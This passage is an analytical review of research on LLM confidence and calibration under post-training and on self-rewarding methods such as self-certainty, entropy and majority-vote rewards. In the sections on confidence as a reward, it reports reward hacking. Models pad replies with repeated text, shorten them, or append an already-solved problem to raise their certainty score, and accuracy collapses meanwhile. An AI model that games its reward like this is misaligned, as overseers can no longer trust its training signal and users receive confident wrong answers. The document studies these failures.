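Xie and colleagues conclude that the training objective determines how reliable confidence is. SFT maximises the likelihood of the training data, so it pulls the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in that data, whereas GRPO and DPO pull them towards whatever scores best. Compared with the starting model, both GRPO and DPO lowered calibration error and only DPO lowered AUROC, although Xie and colleagues write that both methods made confidence less reliable.

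They attribute the lower calibration error to higher accuracy, but that can't be the whole explanation. Getting more answers right does narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy when nearly every answer has a confidence close to 100%. On trivia without documents, however, calibration error fell from 0.255 to 0.191 under GRPO and to 0.172 under DPO, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point.

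The starting model had also already been through GRPO, so the experiment shows that more reinforcement learning did little further harm to an overconfident model. It does not show how reinforcement learning would affect a well-calibrated one. Another weakness of the DPO run is that the rejected alternative for mathematics and trivia answers was an empty string, so those pairs taught the model to give an answer but did not contrast right answers with wrong ones.

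SFT's success also depended on its data, which included right and wrong answers from the model itself, each labelled "Yes" or "No" for correctness. SFT therefore trained the same signal that the researchers later measured. Its loss on those labels is a proper scoring rule, so the true probability gives the best expected score. GRPO used the same labels but gave a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one, which favours certainty just as it does for answers A, B and C. This is good evidence that the objective matters when the data contain such labels, but it doesn't show that SFT on ordinary example answers without them would calibrate a model.

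Xie and colleagues used these probabilities in a gate that retrieved documents whenever confidence in a trivia answer was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered retrieval from 25.0% to 30.6% with the starting model, but from 1.6% to 83.5% after SFT. Nearly all the starting model's scores were close to 0 or 1, so the threshold gave the developer almost no control over how often the gate retrieved documents.

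### Base models and their post-trained versions

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which had only been pre-trained, with their instruction-tuned versions. Each model answered 22,267 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, always choosing the most probable next token. The study measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities and counted a wrong answer as a confident error if its confidence was at least 0.95. Two annotators checked 500 of these errors and agreed that 493 were real.

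The last two columns of the table, calculated from their counts, show what share of the answers passed by a gate with a 0.95 threshold would be wrong.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Wrong among passed, base | Wrong among passed, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
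| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

Tuned models also gave more correct answers with high confidence, so the gate's coverage grew. A stricter threshold only partly corrects for the wrong answers that pass. When Huang and colleagues kept the most confident 70% of tuned Mistral's answers that had passed the gate, 21% were still wrong.

The direction of these results is more certain than their size, because the paper's tables are inconsistent. The count for Qwen3 8B rises 35-fold in one table and tenfold in another, and tuning lowers accuracy in one table but raises it in another.

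Some of the increase could come from the chat template, the formatting that marks which text is the user's and which is the model's. To test this, Huang and colleagues also gave three tuned models a plain question-and-answer prompt. Confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models, and the researchers attribute most of the overconfidence to the weights. But removing the template eliminated 49% of the additional confident errors in Mistral, 66% in Qwen3 and 85% in Llama 3, which suggests the template has a larger role. The comparison is also imperfect, because the base models' prompt included two worked examples that the plain prompt lacked. Both the weights and the template affect a deployed chat model, so its developer should calibrate the gate with the template in place.

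The researchers tracked the increase through each stage of Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe for Llama 3.1 8B. The base model made 63 confident errors, compared with 258 after SFT, 621 after DPO and 852 after RLVR. Over the same stages, the share of answers above 0.95 confidence that were wrong rose from 4% to 8%, 12% and 13%. SFT on general example answers quadrupled the number of confident errors here, so SFT doesn't reliably calibrate a model.

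Huang and colleagues attribute DPO's contribution to its loss function, which always falls a little further when the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer widens, so it never stops rewarding more confidence. They tested this by continuing DPO on an instruction-tuned Mistral model with and without a cap on the gap. After eight passes through the data, the model made 2,409 confident errors without the cap and 1,559 with it. After one pass, the numbers were 1,630 and 1,591. Unlimited growth of the gap therefore seems to explain why confident errors increase during long training on the same preferences, but not why tuned models make so many to begin with.

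### Errors that survive resampling

An error due to chance in sampling should disappear when the model answers again. Huang and colleagues tested whether confident errors disappear by taking 1,000 of them from Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B and sampling ten new answers per question at several temperatures. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At a temperature of 0.7, 68.4% of Mistral's errors and 72.3% of Qwen's recurred. At 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, the rates were 44.1% and 49.5%. The correct answer rarely appeared instead.

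These figures probably count only errors that most or all of the ten samples repeated. A three-token answer with an average token probability of 0.95 has a total probability of about 0.86, so a new sample at temperature 1 should match it at least 86% of the time.

A gate based on agreement among samples therefore fails on such errors, because agreement measures how concentrated the model's answers are. If a model gives an answer a probability of 90%, its samples will agree equally often whether that answer is right or wrong. The four errors that DeepSeek Flash repeated in every sample in Meyer and colleagues' study were of this kind. In a test by Huang and colleagues on Llama 3, checking agreement caught 6.8% of the confident errors while keeping 97.4% of the right answers.

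Among answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, agreement had an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral and 0.52 for Qwen. This is partly a selection effect, because answers with such high probabilities nearly always recur, whether they are right or wrong. Still, agreement adds almost nothing as a second check behind a strict gate on token probability. The entropy of the final layer's output, which measures how the remaining probability is spread over other tokens, did somewhat better, at 0.69 and 0.73.

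Huang and colleagues trained probes on Mistral's activations to tell confident right answers from confident errors, fitting a new probe to each version of the model. Near the final layer, the probes' AUROC was 0.81 before the additional DPO training and 0.80 after ten passes. DPO had made the output more certain, but the probes could still separate right answers from wrong ones about as well as before.

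### Confidence that comes before the reasoning

Models that write out their reasoning could in principle become confident only as the evidence accumulates. Gai, Zeng and colleagues tested this in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) by cutting off a model's reasoning at eleven evenly spaced points from start to finish. At each point they had the model answer several times and recorded how often it gave its eventual answer. They call confidence premature if this share doesn't clearly rise as the reasoning progresses.

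In two 32-billion-parameter models, reasoning with premature confidence contained more logical flaws on all four benchmarks, according to a separate model that checked each step. The difference was large for commonsense questions (0.47 flaws per answer versus 0.17) but small for graduate-level science (2.78 versus 2.50). Flaws were more common even among correct answers, so knowing the answer, which would also make a model confident from the start, doesn't explain them. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) likewise found high early confidence in reasoning that relied on shortcuts.

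Gai and colleagues conclude that rewarding only the final answer amplifies premature confidence. They base this on training Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Some checkpoints stopped reasoning and wrote only the final equation. When the researchers made one of these checkpoints write explanations, it solved 59% of 100 problems, compared with 98% for a checkpoint that had kept reasoning. Premature confidence appeared in 55% of its explanations, compared with 24% for the other checkpoint. This shows that reinforcement learning can lead to premature confidence, but comparing two trained checkpoints doesn't establish how much training added. Premature confidence was already more common in larger Qwen3 models before any reinforcement learning.

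If the model has settled on its answer before it starts to reason, restarting the reasoning halfway through will mostly reproduce that answer, so the agreement gives a gate little evidence about whether the reasoning supports it.

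## What happens when confidence is the reward?

Rewarding right answers makes a model more confident as a side effect. Some developers instead reward the confidence itself, which requires no answer key because the reward is computed from numbers the model already produces. But training then raises the same signal that a gate would use. Accuracy often rises in short runs, almost as much as it does with an answer key, but in longer runs it usually falls while the reward keeps rising.

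### Confidence written as a reward

Suppose a reply has T tokens. At each position t the model computes a probability distribution p_t over its whole vocabulary and then writes one token, y_t. The common rewards are these:

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ p_t) |
| Negative entropy | −(1/T) Σ H(p_t) |
| Sequence probability | p_1(y_1) × p_2(y_2) × … × p_T(y_T) |
| Average log-probability | (1/T) Σ log p_t(y_t) |
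| Majority vote | 1 if the reply ends in the most common answer among N samples, otherwise 0 |

U is the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability. KL(U ‖ p_t) measures how far p_t is from U. H is entropy, which is highest for a uniform distribution and zero when one token has all the probability.

Self-certainty and negative entropy can rank two distributions in opposite orders. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give an entropy of 0.94 and a self-certainty of 0.43. Probabilities of 40%, 30%, 29.99% and 0.01% give a higher entropy, 1.09, because three tokens are nearly tied, but they also give a higher self-certainty, 1.75. Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so it mostly measures how little probability the model assigns to implausible tokens. At any given position, neither quantity depends on which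 token the model writes next.

Majority vote turns agreement among samples into a reward. If three of eight samples end with the answer 12 and no other answer appears more than twice, those three get a reward of 1 and the other five get 0. The winning answer needs more votes than any other, but it doesn't need more than half.

### Why the most common answer takes over

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what repeated majority-vote training does to a single question. They start from the usual objective of reward minus a KL penalty of strength β. The policy that maximises it is

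π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward for reply y, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. With a majority-vote reward, this multiplies the probability of every reply that ends in the majority answer by e^(1/β). All other replies keep their original weight before the rescaling. If the majority answer had a total probability of p, its new probability is

p* = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

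Each round multiplies the odds on the majority answer, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer with a probability of 0.40 has odds of 0.67, and multiplying by 2.72 raises them to 1.81, a probability of 0.64. If each new policy serves as the reference for the next round, the probability can reach 0.83 after the second round and 0.93 after the third. These are upper limits, because a real update moves only part of the way to the optimum. The calculation is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. A gate that requires 80% agreement would probably withhold a wrong answer like this before training, but would usually pass it after two or three full rounds.

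He et al. prove that p converges to 1 if the majority answer stays the same throughout training and each update raises its probability. The proof needs a slightly stronger second assumption, that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum. In the limit, replies that end in any other answer have zero probability, while replies that end in the majority answer keep their relative probabilities. If every update reached its optimum, the probability left for other answers would eventually be multiplied by e^(−1/β) each round, or about 0.37 for β = 1. Smaller updates converge more slowly.

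The researchers checked this on four mathematics problems, training on one at a time and drawing 1,024 samples for each vote. At first, the most common answer to each problem made up between 7% and 15% of the samples. After 50 steps, the same answers each made up more than 98%. An answer that the model gives only one time in fifteen can therefore become nearly certain if every other answer is less common.

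The theorem assumes that the reference is reset to the current policy each round. An ordinary KL penalty instead compares the policy with a fixed copy of the starting model. With β = 1, such a penalty would hold the answer's probability in the example at 0.64 however long training lasted. But developers use much smaller penalties, and at β = 0.005, a common setting, the limit is indistinguishable from 1. Keeping the probability below 0.90 would require a β of about 0.38. This is consistent with a majority-vote run by He and colleagues, in which adding a penalty of 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

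Sharpening gradually makes it harder for a gate to separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the majority answer starts with a probability of 0.60 on questions where it is right and 0.40 where it is wrong. After three full rounds with β = 1, the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.93. Right answers still have the higher probability, so a gate that could read the probabilities exactly would only need a stricter threshold. A gate that measures agreement among eight samples has more difficulty, because the samples are now unanimous on 77% of the questions with a right majority and 56% of those with a wrong one. After six rounds, the figures are 99% and 97%, so agreement is almost useless to the gate.

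### Reward up, accuracy down

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 math problems. They drew eight samples per problem and used no KL penalty. A comparison run used the same settings but took its rewards from the true answers instead of a majority vote. At first, majority-vote training matched or beat the comparison run on three sets of competition problems. Later, the samples agreed more and more, while the accuracy of the rewards and the model's test scores fell.

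Tuning delayed the collapse but rarely prevented it. The collapse came sooner when the model drew more samples, even though more samples should make each vote more reliable. Runs with 32 samples collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, whereas runs with eight or fewer lasted for a full pass through the data. Splitting each batch into mini-batches of one, so that the model made many updates on votes from an older version of itself, caused collapse within 20 steps. A run that combined the most stable settings still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. A larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, became unstable sooner than the 1.7-billion-parameter one.

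He et al. call the collapse inevitable for every reward of this kind. Their own results for self-certainty are less clear. Its accuracy changed little across the sample counts they tried, and a KL penalty seemed to prevent collapse, but these runs were short.

The sharpening theorem can't explain how far accuracy fell. If every question kept its original majority answer, accuracy on the training questions would settle at the level of the starting model's majority vote, which is usually higher than the accuracy of a single sample. But He and colleagues trained seven models until fewer than 1% of the rewards matched those the true answers would have given. At that point, nearly all the samples agreed and nearly all were wrong, presumably including many on questions the model had at first got right. So the theorem's assumption of a stable majority must have failed, probably because the theorem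 treats each question separately, while the model uses the same weights for all of them. An update that makes the samples agree on one question also changes the answers to others.

The failures also depend on the reward. He and colleagues compared five and found three patterns:

- With self-certainty and majority vote, accuracy declined slowly.
- With sequence probability, replies became very short. Every additional token multiplies the reward by a number below 1, so 100 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each score 0.37, while ten such tokens score 0.90.
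- With negative entropy and average log-probability, the model padded its replies with repeated text. Repetition is easy to predict. If 100 tokens have an average entropy of 0.5, adding 400 repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.01 lowers the average to 0.11.

A developer can easily notice short or repetitive replies, but the slow decline is more dangerous for a gate because the replies can still look normal.

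To see what happens to individual answers, the researchers trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, with average log-probability as the reward. In each run they tracked the model's default answer, which is the one it gives when it always picks the most probable token. In 22 runs, the default answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. Training could correct those two answers only because the sample with the highest reward was usually correct, even though the default answer was wrong.

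### The gains reported for Intuitor

*Learning to Reason Without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Intuitor, the best-known method that uses confidence as a reward. Intuitor replaces the usual answer-key check in GRPO with self-certainty, so training favours replies with higher self-certainty than the average for their question.

Training Qwen2.5-3B with Intuitor on MATH, a set of 7,500 competition problems, raised its accuracy on MATH500, a standard test of 500 such problems, from 54.4% to 61.2%. Training on true answers raised it to 63.6%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 67.3% to 79.2% with Intuitor and to 82.6% with true answers. Neither run trained on code generation, but Intuitor raised accuracy on a test of it from 9.3% to 15.3%, while accuracy was 8.5% after training on true answers.

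The 3-billion-parameter model made nearly all of its improvement in mathematics in the first 10 updates. It then scored 61.8% on MATH500 and 81.1% on GSM8K, both slightly above its final results. The 1.5-billion-parameter version improved more, from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but its starting score was low mainly because it couldn't handle chat-style prompts and produced repetitive nonsense.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a variant that maximised self-certainty directly, by gradient descent on the model's own probabilities. Accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed. This variant can raise the score by making the distributions more extreme on any text, without producing better replies. Intuitor only makes some of the model's replies more likely than others, and because it rescales the scores within each group, a general rise in certainty is not rewarded by itself. That removes the most direct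 way to inflate the reward, though the model can still learn to write in ways that score well.

Another variant scored replies with a frozen copy of the starting model. After about 100 updates, the model being trained had learned to add an extra, already solved problem to the end of its answer. This easy text raised the average certainty, but replies became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the current version of the model provided the scores, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that an up-to-date scorer prevents such exploitation.

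On MATH500, self-certainty separated right from wrong replies better after Intuitor training than after training on true answers, which could help a gate. But Intuitor raised self-certainty overall, so a threshold set before training would let through more replies, including wrong ones. To get the benefit, a developer would have to set a new threshold after training.

### Why the gains don't last

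Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained several models on MATH with self-certainty, negative entropy or average log-probability as the reward. These are the accuracies they report for self-certainty with Qwen2.5-3B and its instruction-tuned version:

| Step | MATH500, base | MATH500, tuned | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4% | 63.6% | 64.9% | 86.0% |
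| 20 | 58.3% | 62.1% | 77.8% | 82.1% |
| 40 | 52.6% | 59.1% | 75.6% | 80.2% |
| 80 | 45.4% | 49.6% | 67.0% | 74.5% |

The base model improved for about 20 steps and then declined, while the tuned model got worse from the start. The other two rewards did no better with these models, and training collapsed in several runs.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the base model's MATH500 answers by whether they were right and whether they were in the required format. Before training, 291 were right, but 31 of those were in the wrong format. After 20 steps, 289 were right and only one of those was in the wrong format, so the early gain on this test came entirely from better formatting. After 40 steps, the number of right answers had fallen further. The paper puts it at 235, but its own breakdown adds up to 261, and it seems to have swapped the totals for right and wrong answers. Reasoning did decline, but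 about half as much as the paper states.

They attribute the decline to the loss of words such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively", where a model tends to be uncertain about what comes next. Rewarding certainty discourages these words and the reconsidering that comes with them. In 40 steps, they fell from 0.7% to 0.3% of the base model's output. At first this helps a model that would otherwise keep checking its work until it ran out of space, but later the model commits to its first attempt.

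The pattern has exceptions. With negative entropy as the reward, Qwen3-4B rose from 59.1% to 78.8% on MATH500 over 80 steps. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics, also kept improving to the end of the run. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such a model knows enough to reason well with less hesitation. But 80 steps may have been too few to see a decline. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that the same model, again trained on MATH, collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was self-certainty, but stayed stable when it was majority vote.

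Self-certainty can also fail as a reward in longer runs, even with an up-to-date scorer. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated Intuitor training on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on held-out MATH problems fell to zero. The up-to-date scorer had blocked one exploit in one experiment, but training still rewarded the model for becoming more certain, whether or not its answers were right.

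Lu and colleagues propose a more selective reward, called SIF. It sorts the tokens of each reply from most to least certain and compares replies at several points along this ranking. One reply beats another if it is more certain at enough of these points, and it earns a reward only if it beats at least three quarters of the others. A mostly uncertain reply can therefore no longer earn a reward because of a few very certain passages. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the final SIF checkpoint averaged 39.2% over 12 benchmarks, compared with 34.5% for the best Intuitor checkpoint and 24.0% before training. On Qwen3-1.7B, the corresponding averages were 45.3%, 43.5% and 39.2%.

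That comparison favours Intuitor, because the researchers chose its best checkpoint by measuring accuracy on labelled problems. A developer with no labels would not know when to stop training. SIF seems to make stopping less urgent, which is a practical advantage. But SIF also beat training on true answers for both Qwen models, even though its reward does not depend on whether an answer is right, which suggests that the comparison run could have been stronger.

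### When does it help?

Zhang et al. argue that the outcome depends on the model's entropy before training. They averaged the weights of a base model and its tuned version in different proportions. Mixtures close to the base model, which had high entropy, improved with self-certainty training, while those with 20% or more of the tuned weights hardly improved. The majority-vote runs of He et al. seem to contradict this, because base models had higher entropy than their supervised fine-tuned versions yet collapsed sooner. In the Qwen family, more than 80% of a fine-tuned model's rewards stayed accurate throughout training, while the base model's share fell to nearly zero by step 200.

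The two findings are compatible if entropy mainly determines how much a model can gain early on. A base model often has the right answer but fails to present it properly, and sharpening fixes that quickly. How long the gains last depends more on how often the model's preferred answer is right. He et al. likewise conclude from their single-problem runs that the method works where confidence already tracks correctness. This requirement is awkward for a confidence gate, which also needs confidence to track correctness.

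Yet training on majority votes can make a model more accurate than its original votes. He and colleagues trained two mathematics models this way on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a competition for school students. Before training, a majority vote among 1,024 samples from the 7-billion-parameter model was right on 50.8% of the problems. After training, single samples were right 68.1% of the time. Training could not have produced this result just by making the model more likely to give its original majority answer to each question.

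Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation. Each training update sums the weight changes from all the questions in a batch. At ordinary batch sizes, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a question comes from that question itself, so a wrong vote has little effect on its own question. The effect of wrong votes depends instead on whether they push the weights in a common direction across the batch. If they push in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, while the right votes add up.

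They tested this by computing the updates that majority vote and true answers would each produce on the same samples. Across five models, the two updates pointed in the same direction, within measurement error. In one batch, the vote was wrong on 76 questions, but the overall update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them. They also corrupted the true labels on purpose. The update kept its direction when they flipped up to 30% of the labels at random, but the direction was lost when they flipped the same share by a fixed rule that marked the longest right replies as wrong and the shortest wrong ones as right.

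This supports majority vote more than it supports Intuitor. Wilson and colleagues found that rewards which favour the same kind of reply on every question, such as confident replies, matched the true-answer update less well. Such a reward makes the same mistake on every question, so its errors add up. The comparison also leaves out questions whose samples were all right or all wrong (92 of 256 in the main batch). A model trained on true answers learns nothing from these questions, but majority vote can still reinforce a wrong answer if the samples give several different ones and it is the most common. The agreement also holds only for one update at a time, and over a whole run, training on true answers still ended ahead.

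Small datasets are safer for a different reason. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on subsets of DAPO-17k. Accuracy remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the rewards stopped tracking correctness. They repeated the three smallest settings with three random seeds and got the same result. The model trained on 32 problems also moved only half as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as the one trained on 512. They attribute this to the model memorizing answers to a few problems and leaving the rest of its behavior mostly unchanged.

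In a more extreme test, they picked 32 problems on which nearly all the majority votes were wrong. After 100 steps, all the majority votes were wrong and agreement was approaching 100%, yet accuracy on two sets of competition problems had improved. The improvement may have come from better formatting or from the kind of cancellation that Wilson and colleagues describe.

These results make a fair case for test-time training, in which a developer trains a model on the questions it has to answer. Average accuracy is likely to rise, but training can make the confidence gate less reliable on those questions. In the 32-problem test, the wrong answers became confident errors on the questions the model had trained on. A developer who wants to gate such answers by agreement would do better to record the agreement before training starts.

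### Why outside checks avoid this ceiling

Suppose the right answer to a programming question has a probability of 1%, and a wrong one has 40%. Majority vote rewards the wrong answer. After five full rounds with β = 1, the right answer's probability would fall to about 0.02%. If the reward comes from running the code, the same formula multiplies the odds of the right answer instead, and five rounds raise its probability from 1% to 60%. The test result doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so training can favour an answer to which the model assigns a low probability.

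The model still has to produce that answer before a test can reward it. With eight samples per question, an answer with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups of samples. The method also needs tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one, such as code with good tests or proofs in a formal language.

He et al. tried to show the benefit on the number puzzle Countdown. The model computed the reward by judging its own solutions, rather than having a program do it, and a prompt told it to check the numbers and work out the result. This led to higher accuracy than rewarding average log-probability. At around step 200, the judgments became less accurate as the model began to exploit them, but then recovered. With the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy rose from above 60% to over 80%. Both versions of the checking prompt worked for this model, but the base model could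 learn from only one.

The experiment shows that a model's judgment of a finished answer can be a better signal than its certainty while writing it, at least when the check is simple arithmetic. It is weaker evidence for outside checks, because the model judged its own answers and could make the same mistakes again. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that the less a reward depends on independent evidence, the more vulnerable it becomes to correlated errors and exploitation. By that standard, a compiler or a test suite is a better source of reward than a model's judgment of its own work.

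Outside checks remove the limit on accuracy, but they don't prevent overconfidence, which Ma and colleagues trace to any training that rewards whole replies for being correct.

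## What happens when only confident answers are kept as training data?

A developer can use the gate only to choose training data, fine-tuning the model on the answers that pass instead of rewarding confidence. In the example of 1,000 answers, the gate passed 480 right answers and 120 wrong ones, which cut the share of wrong training targets from 40% to 20%.

The method is closer to a confidence reward than it looks. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, show that fine-tuning a model on unfiltered samples from its own distribution should change nothing on average. If the model gives answer y with probability p(y), the average push on its weights is

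Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to 1. A gate upsets this balance. If g(y) is 1 for an answer that passes and 0 for one that doesn't, the average push becomes Σ p(y) g(y) ∇ log p(y), which is the direction that most increases the model's chance of passing the gate. The first update on filtered answers therefore points the same way as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for passing. Later updates differ because fine-tuning reuses stored answers, but the filter starts the same sharpening.

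### One round with the 1,000 answers

Fine-tuning reinforces the 120 confident errors exactly as it reinforces the 480 confident right answers. The gate discards the 120 right answers that the model was less sure of, although the model would probably have learned more from them. It also discards the 280 less confident errors. Nothing in training lowers the probability of those errors or supplies the right answers, so the model gets no correction on the questions where it most needs it.

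If training affected only the questions in the data, the model would become more confident in its 600 kept answers and its other 400 answers would not change. Accuracy would stay at 60%. Any improvement has to come from generalisation, so training on the kept answers must also improve the model's answers to the withheld questions.

Suppose it does, and training corrects 56 of the 280 withheld errors but makes 12 of the 120 withheld right answers wrong. Accuracy rises to 64.4%. But suppose training also raises confidence, so that half of the withheld answers, right and wrong alike, now clear the old threshold. The gate then passes 562 right answers and 238 wrong ones, and its error rate rises from 20% to 30%. The next round's training data would be worse even though the model is more accurate. A higher threshold would fix this if the newly passed answers still had lower confidence than the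 first 600.

Published results are mixed. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), which combines a small set of true labels with the model's own, the model's labels became more accurate over three rounds. In *AERO* (2026), the system generates harder questions for itself each round, and the accuracy of its majority-vote labels fell to 35% by the fifth round. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes an earlier method that led to gains and then collapse. Filtering by agreement delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

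Sumit and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions and train on all its answers, repeating this for five rounds. On 600 separate multiple-choice questions, accuracy barely changed (57.3% to 56.7%), and neither did AUROC (0.711 to 0.704). But the model's average confidence, which the researchers had calibrated at the start, ended 4.9 percentage points above its accuracy. Among the most confident fifth of the answers, the only ones a strict gate would pass, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0% (from 16 to 24 errors out of 120).

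The researchers traced the drift to two common choices: training on each answer twice and never sampling the least likely tokens. In a single run without either, the model's entropy on its own answers stayed flat. None of these runs filtered the answers. When they kept only the more confident half of each round's answers, overconfidence got worse, though they tried this with only one random seed.

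### Confirmation bias in image classifiers

Researchers in image classification had met this problem years earlier. In pseudo-labelling, a network labels images that have no human label and then trains on its own labels. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, call the network's overfitting to its wrong labels "confirmation bias". Training on a wrong label makes the network more certain of the mistake, so its next label is harder to correct.

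One paper tested plain pseudo-labelling on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With 4,000 human-labelled images, pseudo-labelling had an error rate of 11.4%, compared with about 19% for training on the labelled images alone. With 500 labelled images, pseudo-labelling did worse, with an error rate of 52.4% compared with about 44%. The comparison is rough, because the paper measured the two methods on different images and with slightly different settings, but it suggests that pseudo-labels help a network that is already fairly accurate and harm a weak one. The network's certainty about its wrong predictions also rose sharply during training.

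Arazo and colleagues used every image, however confident the network was in its label. A gate would remove many of the wrong labels but keep the ones in which the network was most confident, so it is hard to tell from this experiment how much a gate would help.

### When only passed answers have outcomes

In a running product, users may report mistakes in the answers they see. These reports can expose the 120 confident errors, but they contain nothing about the 400 answers the gate withheld. This is the problem of selective labels, which D'Amour (2025) explains with loans in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if a loan officer approves the loan. The lender can use its records to test a stricter policy, by checking whether the extra applicants it would reject defaulted, but it can't test a more generous one,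 because it has no repayment data for people who never got a loan. Medicine has a related problem called verification bias, in which a diagnostic test can look better or worse than it is if only some patients go on to have the definitive test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces this problem to work in 1983.

In the 1,000-answer example, the developer would see 480 right answers among 600. The model's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 48%, if every withheld answer was wrong, to 88%, if every one was right. If the developer loosened the gate to pass 100 more answers, the error rate could be anywhere from 17% to 31%, and more feedback on the original 600 wouldn't narrow that range. If the model is needlessly unsure about a whole subject, its gate will keep withholding right answers on that subject, and users will never see them to report that they were right.

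### A method that improved accuracy

*Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2025) provides a favourable example, CORE-PO, which trains a model to prefer reasoning it is confident in. For each question, the model writes five answers with reasoning. It then estimates the probability, P(True), that the reasoning is correct, and the probability that the answer is correct given that reasoning. The product of the two is the confidence score. DPO then trains the model to favour higher-scoring answers over lower-scoring ones.

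CORE-PO was compared with SC-PO, an earlier method that trains the model to prefer answers on which its samples agree. The table shows accuracy when the model always chose the most probable next token.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B: before | SC-PO | CORE-PO | Qwen2.5 7B: before | SC-PO | CORE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 84.2% | 85.7% | 86.8% | 90.0% | 91.0% | 91.3% |
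| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 84.5% | 86.0% | 87.5% | 89.1% | 91.0% | 92.2% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 32.4% | 33.7% | 35.5% | 30.6% | 34.3% | 37.5% |
| Hardest MATH problems | 22.6% | 25.1% | 24.6% | 45.4% | 49.6% | 49.6% |

Llama also improved on two tasks outside its training data, from 34.8% to 47.1% at predicting the output of computer code and from 7.2% to 18.8% on a number puzzle.

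A further experiment used the answer key to reward Llama on ARC-Challenge. Rewarding correct answers alone gave 87.4% accuracy, but another model, o4-mini, judged only 73.6% of Llama's reasoning to be correct, down from 79.2% before training. Adding Llama's confidence in its reasoning to the reward raised accuracy to 88.3% and the share of reasoning judged correct to 81.9%. Llama had been reaching right answers with faulty arguments, and its confidence contained some information about those faults that the answer key lacked.

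Unlike a filter that keeps only confident answers, CORE-PO compares answers to the same question, so difficult questions stay in the data, and it makes the lower-scoring answers less likely. Both differences probably help.

The gains are credible but modest, and the controls have weaknesses. Jang and colleagues ran each method once and chose checkpoints by their accuracy on labelled ARC-Challenge questions, so the process did use labels. CORE-PO trained on fresh samples from the current model, while SC-PO used stored ones, so it is unclear how much of CORE-PO's advantage comes from the confidence signal. They also trained on GPQA's main set and tested on the extended set, which contains it, so the model had practised on most of the test questions, though it never saw the answers.

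Confidence also grew faster than correctness. On ARC-Challenge, Llama's average confidence in its reasoning rose from 0.84 to 0.95, while the share of correct reasoning rose only from 79.2% to 81.5%. The gap grew from about 5 percentage points to more than 13. Jang and colleagues warn that miscalibrated confidence can reinforce wrong reasoning.

### The self-confirming loop

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, a paper published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examine how such errors build up when a model's own votes supply its reward. They identify three sources of bias:

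- Noise is the average difference between the reward each answer gets and the reward it deserves.
- Coupling is how closely the reward follows the model's own opinion of its answers.
- Skew is the balance between rewarding wrong answers and failing to reward right ones.

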